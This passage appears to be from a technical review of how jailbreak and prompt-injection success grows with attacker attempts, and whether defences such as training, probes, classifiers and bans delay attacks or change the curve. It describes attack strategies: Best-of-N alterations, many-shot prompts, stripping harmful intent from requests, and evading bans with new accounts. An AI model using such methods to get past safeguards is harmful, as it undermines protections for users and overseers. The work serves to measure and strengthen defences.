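Low repeatability makes little difference to an attacker who needs one answer, but it matters more if the model has to cooperate several times. If every prompt worked 30% of the time, a prompt would work three times in a row only 2.7% of the time. The real average would be higher, because some prompts are much more reliable than others and account for most of the repeated successes.

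### Stopping at the first success

Stopping at the first success saves money but makes it harder to estimate p. If a request breaks on attempt T, the obvious estimate is 1/T. A lucky early success ends the run before later failures can lower the estimate. For a request with p = 0.01, the estimates average 0.047.

Schaeffer and colleagues report that the Best-of-N program sent its attempts in batches of 60. In these calculated averages, the bias is smaller if the records include every result in the last batch.

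| True p | Average estimate, stopping at the first success | Average estimate, finishing the batch of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 10% |
| 1% | 4.7% | 1.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

Batches nearly remove the bias for easy requests, but hard requests still look about three times as easy as they are. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated each exponent in two ways, from the average curve and from the spread of p. The two estimates agreed closely for the mathematics problems, where every problem had 10,000 attempts, but less closely for the jailbreaks. They suspect that the stopping rule explains the difference.

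The stopping rule can also affect the average curve. Hughes and colleagues drew this curve by repeatedly shuffling the recorded results for each request. If the only success came at attempt T, it lands among the first N shuffled results with probability N/T. For a request with p = 0.001, this method gives an average success rate of about 28% at 100 attempts, while the true rate is 9.5%.

The effect on the exponent is smaller. Suppose the true failure rate follows a power law with an exponent of 0.3. Over most of the range, the shuffled curve would have the same slope, but its failure rate would be about 23% too low. Shuffling makes no difference at the full budget of 10,000 attempts, so the curve would return to the true value there, and its slope over the last tenfold increase in attempts would be only about 0.19. This false flattening can't be the main influence on GPT-4o's curve, which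 bent the other way.

A suitable likelihood avoids the bias. A likelihood is the probability of the observed results under a proposed distribution of p, and the best-fitting distribution is the one that makes it largest. Each request contributes one factor, averaged over the proposed distribution:

- If it first broke at attempt T, the factor is the average of p(1 − p)^(T−1).
- If it resisted all n attempts, the factor is the average of (1 − p)^n.

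For a Beta distribution, the first average is B(α + 1, β + T − 1)/B(α, β), and the second is the Beta formula for the failure rate after n attempts. Feng and colleagues derived a more general version in which the number of successes and the number of attempts can both vary by request. That version works here without correction because the stopping rule changes the likelihood only by a factor that doesn't depend on α or β.

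When all requests have the same p, the method amounts to dividing total successes by total attempts. With 1,000 requests at p = 0.01, the program would make about 100,000 attempts and record 1,000 successes, which gives the correct 1%. If people overturn a success, the request should count as having resisted the attempts made so far, not all 10,000.

### Requests that resist every attempt

A request with no successes gives little information about its p. Leaving it out makes the curve too high, while setting its p to zero makes the curve too low.

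Suppose half the requests have p = 0.02 and the other half have p = 0.001, and a tester makes 100 attempts on each. About 52% of the requests will have no successful attempts, most of them from the half with p = 0.001. The table below shows what the tester would then predict for 1,000 attempts.

| Treatment of the unbroken requests | Predicted success at 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | near 100% |
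| Set p to zero | 48% |
| True value | 82% |

Leaving out requests on which attacks rarely or never succeed makes the model look weaker than it is. Biroli measured this effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Fitting each request separately required at least three successes, which left 80 of the 100 requests. The average barrier for those 80 was 2.05, compared with 2.75 when the fit used all 100, so a typical request appeared to have a 13% chance of success per attempt instead of 6%. The spread σ also fell from 1.89 to 1.36, which would nearly double the predicted long-run drift of the exponent.

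Setting p to zero for requests that survived the test creates a false plateau, because it assumes they can never break. Feng and colleagues used this method as a baseline to predict success at 1,000 attempts from 100 attempts per request. Its average error was 12 percentage points. With one grader, it predicted 67% success for random alterations against GPT-4.1-mini, but the measured rate was 89%.

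The solution is to treat these requests as censored data, a term from survival analysis. If a patient is still alive when a medical study ends, the researchers know only that the patient lived at least that long. Similarly, a request that resists 10,000 attempts probably has a low p, but not necessarily zero. The factor (1 − p)^n in the likelihood favours small values of p without requiring p to be zero.

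Schaeffer and colleagues use a similar method. They group all requests whose p is too small to measure and fit a distribution that gives this group the right share of the total. With either method, predictions at much larger budgets still depend on the assumed distribution.

### Why the exponent belongs to the request set

Even with a perfect grader and likelihood, an exponent fitted to one set of requests wouldn't transfer to others. Feng and colleagues warn that their fitted values are "not universal constants".

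Adding requests that break immediately lowers the failure rate without changing the exponent at large budgets. Doubling a prompt set this way would halve the failure rate. Other changes to the set alter the type of curve. Adding unbreakable requests can turn a power law into a plateau, and removing the hardest requests can turn it into an exponential fall, so the same model could show any of the three depending on the prompt set.

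Screening requests in advance can also change the measured exponent. In the earlier Beta example with α = 0.4 and β = 4, suppose a benchmark's builders keep only the requests that have already resisted 100 attempts on the same model. The per-attempt success probabilities of the remaining requests follow a Beta distribution with the same α but β = 104. Success within 100 new attempts drops from about 74% to 24%. Between 10 and 100 attempts, the measured exponent drops from 0.35 to 0.10, although both curves eventually approach an exponent of 0.4.

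Biroli's results on two public prompt sets differ in this way. Both tests used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the same noise strength and the same graders. According to the HarmBench grader, 86 of 200 HarmBench requests (43%) resisted 1,950 alterations. Under the barrier model fitted to the AdvBench results, only about 17% of AdvBench requests would resist that many.

The spread of difficulty (σ) also differed. With Granite as the grader, it was about 0.77 on HarmBench and 0.55 on AdvBench, so the exponent would drift about half as fast on HarmBench in the long run. Part of the HarmBench spread came from its mix of subjects. The average barrier in its six categories ranged from 2.6 to 3.8, or typical success rates of about 7% and 2% per attempt. With the stricter grading, the differences between categories were no longer statistically significant.

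## Whether defences delay attacks or change the curve

A defence can shift the curve sideways, so that every level of success takes, say, ten times as many attempts. It can lower the exponent, so that each tenfold increase in attempts removes a smaller share of the remaining failures. It can also make some requests impossible to break, so that the success rate levels off below 100%. These effects can look identical in a small test but lead to very different success rates after many attempts.

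Suppose an attack on an undefended model succeeds on 60% of requests within 100 attempts, and the failure rate follows a power law with an exponent of 0.3. Each of the three defences in the table cuts success at 100 attempts to 20%.

| Defence | 100 attempts | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1 million | Attempts needed for 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 80% | 90% | 97% | 1,000 |
| Tenfold delay | 20% | 60% | 80% | 95% | 10,000 |
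| Exponent cut to 0.1 | 20% | 36% | 50% | 68% | about 100 million |
| Two thirds of requests unbreakable | 20% | 27% | 30% | 32% | never |

A defence that divides every request's single-attempt success probability p by ten delays attacks tenfold. To lower the exponent, a defence has to reduce p by a larger factor on hard requests than on easy ones. For example, replacing every p with p³ would cut the exponent from 0.3 to 0.1. A request with p = 0.1 would become 100 times harder, and one with p = 0.01 would become 10,000 times harder.

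### Training against many-shot prompts

The best-known evidence that defences only delay attacks comes from many-shot jailbreaking, where the negative log-probability of a harmful response falls as a power of the number of examples in the prompt. Anil and colleagues found that both supervised training and reinforcement learning raised the intercept of this power law but left its exponent unchanged.

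In the earlier example with C = 20 and an exponent of 0.5, the attack reaches 50% success at about 830 shots. If training doubles C, the attack needs about 3,300 shots. If training halves the exponent instead, it needs about 690,000. At 300 tokens per shot, 3,300 shots take about a million tokens, which already fits in some models' context windows, while 690,000 shots take about 200 million. Training that only raises C therefore protects a model less as context windows grow.

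Ackerman and Panickssery changed the slope. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples, which included ordinary conversations and many-shot attacks followed by an appropriate reply. They also tried input sanitisation, where the company hosting the model removes from the input the special markers that separate the user's words from the model's, so the attacker has to imitate them with ordinary text.

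The table gives the slopes measured with up to 48 shots. A negative slope means that more shots make the harmful reply more likely.

| Test set | Sanitisation only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, same source as the training data | −0.022 | −0.011 | −0.013 |
| Harmful requests, second source | −0.003 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| Harmful requests, third source | −0.007 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
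| Insults to the user | −0.013 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

After training, extra shots no longer made the attack more successful on three of the four sets, and almost none of the longest attacks worked. The trained model also refused fewer harmless requests that looked dangerous.

This shows that training can flatten the curve, at least on one small model. It doesn't show whether the curve stays flat at hundreds of shots, because the test attacks were about as long as the training attacks. On the first set, the slope was still negative.

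### Safety training and other attacks

The effect of training also depends on the attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra reinforcement learning for safety. An attacker that rewrote its prompt after each failure needed 43% more compute to reach 50% success against the safety-trained version, and one that used ready-made templates needed 16% more. But the success rate of gradient search within ten steps rose from 36% against the original to 67% against the safety-trained version.

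The training seems to have done more than delay the rewriting attack. Success within ten steps fell from 98% to 75%. If each step had the same chance of success against the original model, an attack that needed 43% more steps would still have succeeded about 94% of the time within ten steps. The training may have made some requests much harder than others.

Later training can also weaken a defence. The rewriting attack succeeded on 42% of requests to the Tulu3-8B model after supervised training, 75% after further training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and 79% after a final stage of reinforcement learning.

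Circuit breakers may change the curve in another way. Hughes and colleagues reported that random alterations could still get past them. But in their results, the ranking of requests by difficulty differed more between the protected model and other models than it did among unprotected models. A defence that divided every request's p by the same number would leave the ranking unchanged, so circuit breakers probably protect some requests much more than others. The rankings don't show whether the exponent changed too.

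### More reasoning against more attempts

Reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer, and a developer can let them reason for longer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, OpenAI researchers Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied both the amount of reasoning and the attacker's budget. They tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models, without training them against the attacks.

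In one set of tests, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker controlled that text and tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer, such as the correct answer plus one. The attacker's budget was measured by the number of examples in the prompt, the number of attempts (up to 25, each informed by earlier failures) or the number of steps in a gradient search.

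Larger attack budgets generally raised success, but for many of these attacks, success at any fixed budget fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most tests with malicious instructions hidden in web pages. In a few cases, longer reasoning raised success at first, probably because the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions.

Either a pure delay or a change in the curve's shape could make the success rate tend to zero. Suppose the number of attempts an attacker needs is proportional to the amount of reasoning. Success within 25 attempts would then tend to zero as reasoning increased, but an attacker with unlimited attempts would eventually succeed at any fixed level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues plotted success against the two budgets on grids and didn't fit a formula that would separate these cases.

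Extra reasoning barely helped the model resist requests for help with misuse. At every level of reasoning, the attacker usually succeeded within a few attempts. The attacker often removed the harmful intent from a request and asked for general information on the same subject, which the model's rules allowed. The grader compared the answer with the original request and counted the attack as a success. Zaremba and colleagues attribute these successes to the mismatch between the grader and the rules, not to a failure of robustness. More reasoning can help a model apply its rules correctly, but it doesn't change what the rules allow.

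Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview without knowing how much it was reasoning. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels, about 16 at the middle three and 22.6 at the highest. This looks like a twofold delay, but each average comes from only 20 successful prompts. If attempts were independent, the difference between the lowest and highest levels would be about two standard errors.

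Attackers can also try to make a model more vulnerable by getting it to reason less. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that did this to o1-mini, though o1-preview mostly resisted it. Developers could watch for unusually short reasoning.

Extra reasoning also did little against images that attackers had altered to mislead the model. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) report in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* that attack success on one set of these images fell only from 46% to 39% at the highest level of reasoning. They propose that reasoning helps mainly when a model is already fairly robust, because a model that misreads its input can't reliably apply its rules.

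Researchers told three image-reading models with different amounts of adversarial training (training on attacked inputs) to ignore any text in an image, then ran a gradient search for changes that would make each model repeat that text. For the most robust model, the attacker's loss, which is higher when the target reply is less likely, was 21.1 after 300 steps with the instruction and 12.4 without it. The instruction barely changed the loss for the middle model, and the attack on the least robust model succeeded despite it.

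McDonald and colleagues also tested reasoning directly. Longer reasoning helped a larger model, InternVL 3.5, only a little, but it helped much more after they trained the model's image-reading part to resist attacks.

If reasoning also helped most on the requests that a given model already resists well, it would make those requests even harder to attack and lower the exponent. This is a guess, because McDonald and colleagues compared models rather than requests.

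### Filters, rate limits and bans

Developers also put defences around a model, such as classifiers that check its inputs and outputs. A classifier that blocks a random 90% of the attempts that would have succeeded causes a tenfold delay, and two independent classifiers of this kind cause a hundredfold delay. A classifier that always blocks certain requests creates a plateau.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety document published with the model, includes a test in which Gray Swan gave an automated attacker 200 attempts at prompt injection in each of 40 coding scenarios. Anthropic compared the results with and without probes, which look for malicious instructions in the text an agent retrieves. All the models below used reasoning.

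| Model | Success per attempt, without probes | With probes | Scenarios broken, without probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 31 | 20 |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 | 18 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 27 | 11 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 0.09% | 7 | 5 |

On Fable 5.1, the probes cut the success rate per attempt by a factor of 4.5. If the cut had been equal in every scenario, 200 attempts with probes would be equivalent to about 44 without them. A Beta distribution fitted to the results without probes predicts that the attacker would break about 25 scenarios in 44 attempts, but it broke only 18 in 200 attempts with probes. The same calculation predicts about 25 for Fable 5 and 15 for Opus 5, but the attacker broke 20 and 11.

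These gaps are small for a test with 40 scenarios, but they all suggest that the probes protect some scenarios much better than others. If so, the probes would lower the exponent or cause a plateau, as well as delaying attacks. Gray Swan had trained the attacker against earlier Claude models and didn't adapt it to the newer ones, so an attacker that learned to evade the probes might do better.

A stronger combination, which Anthropic calls auto mode, adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. The Opus 5 system card reports a test with ten attempts in each of 129 web-browsing scenarios. Attacks succeeded in 81 scenarios against Opus 4.8 without safeguards and in one with auto mode. Against Opus 5, they succeeded in 11 without safeguards and in none with auto mode. Zero out of 129 is still consistent with a true rate of about 2%, and ten attempts per scenario reveal little about the success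 rate at 1,000.

Other safeguards work less well. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface, safeguards reduced the attack success rate within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

Rate limits delay an attack but don't change the curve of success against attempts. With a limit of 100 attempts a day, 10,000 attempts take 100 days.

Account bans link attempts that would otherwise be independent, because one failure can prevent all later attempts. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure leads to a ban with probability d. The chance of success before a ban is

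p / (p + d − pd)

If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 5% chance of getting the account banned, the attacker has a 17% chance of succeeding before the ban. Without bans, the attacker would eventually succeed. If the chance of success per attempt is only 0.1%, the chance of succeeding before the ban falls to 2%. Bans therefore create a plateau in each account's success rate, and the plateau is lowest for the hardest requests.

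An attacker who can open new accounts can keep trying past this plateau, so the defence only delays the attack. In the same example, ten accounts raise the chance of success from 17% to 84% for the easier request and from 2% to 18% for the harder one. To keep the plateau, the developer has to recognise that the accounts belong to the same person.

In prompt injection, attackers can also spread their attempts over many victims. Anthropic notes that repeated attempts make detection more likely, but that an attacker can send the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes. A limit on each user's account would do little to stop that.

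### The cost of breaking four models

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, measures the strength of defences in dollars. For its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak building blocks, mostly from public sources, and combined them at random into 1,000 candidate jailbreaks. An experienced tester designed another 500. The team called a candidate universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in any of five areas, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

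| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert candidates | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The cost of finding a first universal jailbreak can only measure a delay. An attacker who draws candidates at random has the same chance of finding one with each draw, 6.3% for Grok and 1.8% for Gemini, so the search against Gemini takes about 3.5 times as many candidates on average. Because the search stops at the first universal jailbreak, its cost doesn't show how success on the remaining requests would grow with a larger budget.

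The dollar amounts also depend heavily on the estimation method. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives a cost of $24 for hacking requests on Grok. Timm and colleagues give a more careful estimate of $206, which accounts for near-duplicates and the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable. They found the same ranking of models under all the assumptions they tried.

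The $14,200 figure is a lower bound that would apply if a universal jailbreak exists. The team found none among 1,000 candidates, which means with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of such candidates work. The bound is the same for all 12 combinations of model and area in which the team found none, so it can't be used to rank those defences.

Two of those combinations are biology on Grok and biology on Gemini, and a grading problem may partly explain them. In a check against human judgments, the automatic grader missed a third of the real successes in biology, so a jailbreak that always worked could score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count. But the tester's candidates included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the older Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, which suggests the newer model's defences improved.

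FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, because they cost more to run. Timm and colleagues note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where the success rate of fixed attacks tends to level off. The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore mean that their defences stop fixed prompts but only delay adaptive attackers. Anthropic describes breaking the cybersecurity safeguards of Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

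One AI assistant withstood 6,000 attempts at prompt injection. If those attempts were independent, their average chance of success was probably below 0.05%. But the software developer Willison (2026) points out that this record doesn't guarantee that a more sophisticated attack would fail.

A model's defences can also be much stronger against some kinds of request than others. In a FAR.AI talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, the speaker says that breaking one model took about five hours for a narrow category of biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. The speaker attributes the difference to the effort companies have put into blocking a few kinds of request.

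### Curves across model generations

Comparing system cards could show whether newer models delay prompt injection or change its curve. Anthropic's cards are the most useful because they give success rates at several numbers of attempts. The Fable 5.1 card reports these results on a set of 1,804 attacks that had worked on various models:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
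| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

Fable 5.1 is clearly harder to attack than Fable 5, but the figures don't show whether its defences delay attacks or make some cases unbreakable. Success rates would be 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.0% if attacks on Fable 5 needed about 8.5 times as many attempts, or if 85% of the vulnerable cases became unbreakable and the rest stayed the same. When success is this rare, it grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts, so the two effects look the same.

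Testing over more attempts would help show whether defences delay attacks or change the curve, but the published curves now cover fewer attempts. VentureBeat reports that the system card for Opus 4.8 gave results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on an older benchmark. Anthropic has since dropped that benchmark because its models were close to the best possible score, and the new one stops at 15 attempts.

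Figures from different cards aren't comparable either. The attack success rate against Opus 5 within 15 attempts was 2.0% in its own card and 4.8% in the Fable 5.1 card, after Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The newer test also sent some requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, when a safety classifier blocked them.

Gray Swan's coding test has a larger budget, and its results without probes show that one model's advantage over another can shrink with more attempts. A single attempt was about 3.5 times as likely to succeed against Fable 5.1 as against Opus 5, but within 200 attempts the attacker broke 31 scenarios on Fable 5.1 and 27 on Opus 5. The table above ranks the two models the other way, with Fable 5.1 harder to attack. That benchmark replays a fixed set of attacks, while the attacker in the coding test refines its attacks as it goes.

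## Which curve best predicts success at untested budgets

Suppose an attack succeeds on 40% of requests at 100 attempts, and a tester wants to predict its success rate with far more attempts. The table extends the curve using two power laws, both with an exponent of 0.3, and a log-linear curve that gains 20 percentage points per tenfold increase in attempts.

| Formula | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | N = 1 million |
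|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law in the failure rate | 40% | 70% | 85% | 96% |
| Power law in −log(ASR) | 40% | 63% | 79% | 94% |
| Log-linear | 40% | 60% | 80% | 120% (impossible) |

At 10,000 attempts, the log-linear prediction lies between those of the two power laws, so measuring a success rate of 80% would do little to show which kind of curve is right. By a million attempts, the log-linear curve no longer works. The two power laws still predict similar success rates, but one leaves 3.8% of requests unbroken and the other 5.6%. If a fifth of the requests can never be broken, success cannot exceed 80%, and all three forecasts for a million attempts are far too high.

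Several teams have tested such forecasts by fitting a formula at small budgets and comparing its predictions with measurements at larger ones. Predictions from power laws and Beta distributions were usually within a few percentage points of the measurements when the number of attempts increased tenfold. For a hundredfold increase, a formula with a drifting exponent did better on the only two models used to compare them, both of which were small.

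### A tenfold increase in attempts

Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law to the negative log of the attack success rate over the first 1,000 attempts, then used it to predict the success rate at 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and speech. The predictions were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points (4.4 for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for speech). On six of the text models, the success rate rose by an average of 15 points between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts, so the predictions accounted for most of the increase.

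The forecasts were consistently too low for models on which the attack ended with a high success rate. One cause is that the team drew the curve as if requests still unbroken after 1,000 attempts would never break. The team then tried giving each of these requests a small chance of success, drawn from a range they had tuned on GPT-4o mini. This cut the error from 5.0 to 3.3 points on GPT-4o and from 3.3 to 0.9 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But for images, the new forecasts were 32 points too high on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 26 points too high on Gemini 1.5 Pro, so an assumption that suits one model can fail badly on a more robust one.

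The success rates that Hughes and colleagues published for text can also be used to compare rival formulas. Each prediction below comes from a curve drawn through the measured rates at 100 and 1,000 attempts and extended to 10,000.

| Model | Measured | Power law in −log(ASR) | Power law in the failure rate | Logistic | Log-linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 95% | 94% | 94% | 95% | 106% |
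| GPT-4o | 89% | 88% | 87% | 90% | 99% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 78% | 76% | 80% | 84% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92% | 94% | 93% | 94% | 104% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 64% | 64% | 58% | 69% | 65% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 51% | 44% | 58% | 48% |
| Average error, in points | | 0.6 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 5.4 |

The average for the log-linear curve counts predictions above 100% as 100%. The power law in −log(ASR) predicts best, mainly because of the two Gemini models, for which attacks had still failed on most requests after 1,000 attempts. The power law in the failure rate holds only at large N, and 1,000 attempts may be too few for those models. On the two models where success had already passed 80%, the two power laws are almost equally accurate.

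This comparison tests the curves' shapes more than their ability to forecast. The published rates at 100 and 1,000 attempts come from shuffled records of the full runs, so they contain information from later attempts. Shuffling also distorts the end of the curve, which could affect the ranking. The team's actual forecasts for text, which used only the first 1,000 attempts, had an average error of 4.4 points. How a forecaster treats requests that no attempt has yet broken may therefore matter more than the choice between the two power laws.

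### Fitting the spread of difficulty

Another approach is to estimate how the single-attempt success probability p varies between requests, then calculate the success curve from that distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with a known exponent. Their estimates of the exponent had about a tenth of the relative error of a straight-line fit. Matching that accuracy with a straight-line fit would have taken 100 to 10,000 times as many samples.

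An error in the exponent affects some forecasts much more than others. In the opening example, the predicted success rate at 10,000 attempts is 85% with the correct exponent, 83% if the exponent is 10% too low, and 87% if it is 10% too high. The same errors change the predicted number of attempts needed for 95% success from about 400,000 to 990,000 and 190,000, respectively.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found that on real data this method consistently predicted too little success at large N. The method sorts requests into groups by their estimated p, and the grouping puts too much weight near zero. They instead fitted a Beta distribution directly to the number of successes and attempts on each request. They also always sampled next from the request with the fewest successes so far, because extra attempts on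 easy requests add little information about success at large N.

Kazdan and colleagues used an average of 1 to 100 attempts per item to predict success at up to 1,000 attempts on jailbreak, mathematics and coding data. Their forecasts were closer to the measured rates than those of either older method, and for some models the mean squared error was more than ten times lower.

They also explain why fitting a line to the success curve can go wrong. The points on the curve come from the same samples, so their errors are correlated, and some points are much more precise than others. The early part of the curve can have a different slope from the rest. For example, suppose the failure rate after N attempts is 0.9·N^(−0.5) + 0.1·N^(−0.1). The first term is larger at small budgets and the second at large ones. A power law through the failure rates at 10 and 100 attempts predicts a failure rate of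 2.7% at 10,000, but the true value is 4.9%.

The straight-line method did especially badly in their tests, often predicting success rates above 100%. But their version treats the success rate itself as a power of N. The formula that Hughes and colleagues fitted can't exceed 100%, so this failure isn't evidence against it.

Feng and colleagues also used a Beta distribution. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts for 12 combinations of attack, target and grader. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline that assumed requests still unbroken after 100 attempts would never break. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but its abstract and main results give 1.66.) The largest error was 6 points, for random alterations against GPT-4.1-mini.

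The version that usually worked best takes only the exponent α from the Beta distribution. It starts from the failure rate measured after n attempts and extends it to N:

1 − ASR@N = (1 − ASR@n)·(n/N)^α

The first row of the opening table uses this calculation. Because it starts from a measured rate, it can partly correct for a Beta distribution that doesn't fit the data perfectly.

Using 200 attempts per request instead of 50 reduced the average error at 1,000 attempts from 2.3 to 1.3 points. Using 40 requests instead of 159 raised the error from 1.7 to 2.9 points. The team also predicted how many attempts three attacks would need to reach 95% success. They predicted 466, 382 and 197, and the attacks needed 484, 320 and 223. These are good results, but the forecasts used 200 attempts per request, so even the largest number needed was only 2.4 times the tested budget.

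### A hundredfold increase

Biroli tested a longer extrapolation, from at most 100 alterations of each request to 10,000, on two small Qwen models. The barrier model, in which the exponent drifts upward, predicted failure rates that were off by a factor of about 1.2 on both models (a difference of 0.09 in base-10 logarithms). The Beta distribution's predictions were off by a factor of about 1.7 on the 3-billion-parameter model (0.22) and nearly 2 on the 7-billion-parameter one (0.29).

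The barrier model also did best when Biroli changed the grader. Its errors ranged from 0.02 to 0.09 across three ways of labelling the responses, compared with 0.10 to 0.29 for the Beta distribution and 0.15 to 1.30 for a plain power law. An error of 1.30 means the prediction was off by a factor of 20. In another test, Biroli fitted the models to half of the requests and predicted the failure rate on the other half. With the stricter labels, the barrier model's errors were 0.02 to 0.07 and the Beta distribution's were 0.11 to 0.21.

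On the smaller model, the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 alterations. The more complicated method became more accurate only after the failure rate had fallen below 0.1%, so a tester interested in a tenfold increase might see no benefit from it.

These forecasts also needed a lot of data. Biroli fitted the barrier model to 30,000 responses per request to predict a run that used only 10,000. The test is good evidence about the shape of the curve, but it doesn't show that a small sample would give the same forecast.

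### Why the errors can't be ranked directly

How often the attack fails determines whether an error of 1.66 percentage points is smaller or larger than a logarithmic error of 0.09. The table shows the range of forecasts each error allows.

| True failure rate | Forecasts within 1.66 points | Forecasts within 0.09 on the log scale |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48% to 52% | 41% to 62% |
| 10% | 8.3% to 11.7% | 8.1% to 12.3% |
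| 1% | 0% to 2.7% | 0.8% to 1.2% |

Percentage points suit someone who wants to know whether an attack will work on most requests. The logarithmic measure is better for a developer who wants to know how many requests a very large attack will still fail on, because it distinguishes a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.1%.

The tests also differ in difficulty. Feng and colleagues and Hughes and colleagues extrapolated over a tenfold increase in budget, and Biroli over a hundredfold increase. Some curves were already close to 100% where the forecast began, which leaves little room for error in percentage points. Schaeffer and colleagues measured errors in the exponent, not in the success rate. Only comparisons within one study, on the same data and with the same error measure, show that one method predicts better than another.

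### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

A company that serves millions of users also needs to know how dangerous the worst of their prompts will be. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) predicted this from a much smaller sample of prompts. It measured each prompt's elicitation probability, p, the chance that one response to that exact prompt shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt with p = 0.1% will usually look safe in a test, but its p still shows how close it is to being dangerous.

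They first convert p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Higher scores mean riskier prompts. The score is about −1.9 for p = 0.1%, −0.8 for 10% and 0.4 for 50%. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts with a score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of this share is close to a straight line at high scores:

log S(ψ) = b − aψ

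Here a and b are constants. Among n prompts, the highest score should be roughly the one that a single prompt in n exceeds. Setting S(ψ) = 1/n and solving for the score gives

ψ = (b + log n)/a

Converting the score back into a probability gives

−log p = e^(−b/a)·n^(−1/a)

So −log p for the worst prompt follows a power law in the number of prompts. Hughes and colleagues fitted a law of the same form, but their p was an average over a set of requests, not the value for one prompt.

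Jones and colleagues find a and b by fitting a line through the ten highest scores. In a sample of 1,000 prompts, the highest score corresponds to a share of about 1 in 1,000 and the tenth highest to about 10 in 1,000. Suppose the top prompt has p = 1% and the tenth has p = 0.1%. Then −log p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6, when n grows tenfold. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase, the highest p should be about 5% among 10,000 prompts, 13% among 100,000 and 26% among a million.

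The line may not stay straight. If the scores follow a bell curve, for example, log S bends downward, and a line through the ten highest scores will overestimate the risk by more the further it is extended. In one application, Jones and colleagues found slight overestimates that grew with the length of the forecast.

The main test covered 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each question, and the team used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. To save computing time, they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer.

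| Result | Line through the ten highest scores | Bell curve fitted to all the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can make an unsafe model look safe. Forecasts from the line through the highest scores were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. But the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Increasing the sample from 100 to 1,000 prompts cut the average error from 2.0 to 1.3 powers of ten.

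A smaller test counted any response containing a key piece of dangerous information. The team sampled 100 to 500 responses to each prompt and predicted the highest probability of such a response among up to 10,000 prompts. The average error was 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of about 1.5. Probabilities in this test were much higher and the extrapolations mostly shorter, so the smaller error doesn't mean the method works better on realistic responses.

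Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model responds once to each of n prompts. This is closer to ASR@N for a single request when each attempt uses a newly written prompt. If the prompts are independent draws, the chance is 1 − (1 − q)^n, where q is the average p over all possible prompts. q is hard to estimate because a few rare prompts can account for nearly all of it. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 has p = 50% and the rest have p = 0. A test of 1,000 prompts would miss the dangerous prompts about 90% of the time, but 100,000 prompts would produce at least one harmful answer over 99% of the time. From 1,000 prompts, the line through the highest scores predicted this combined risk with an average error of 1.3 powers of ten, compared with 2.5 for the bell curve.

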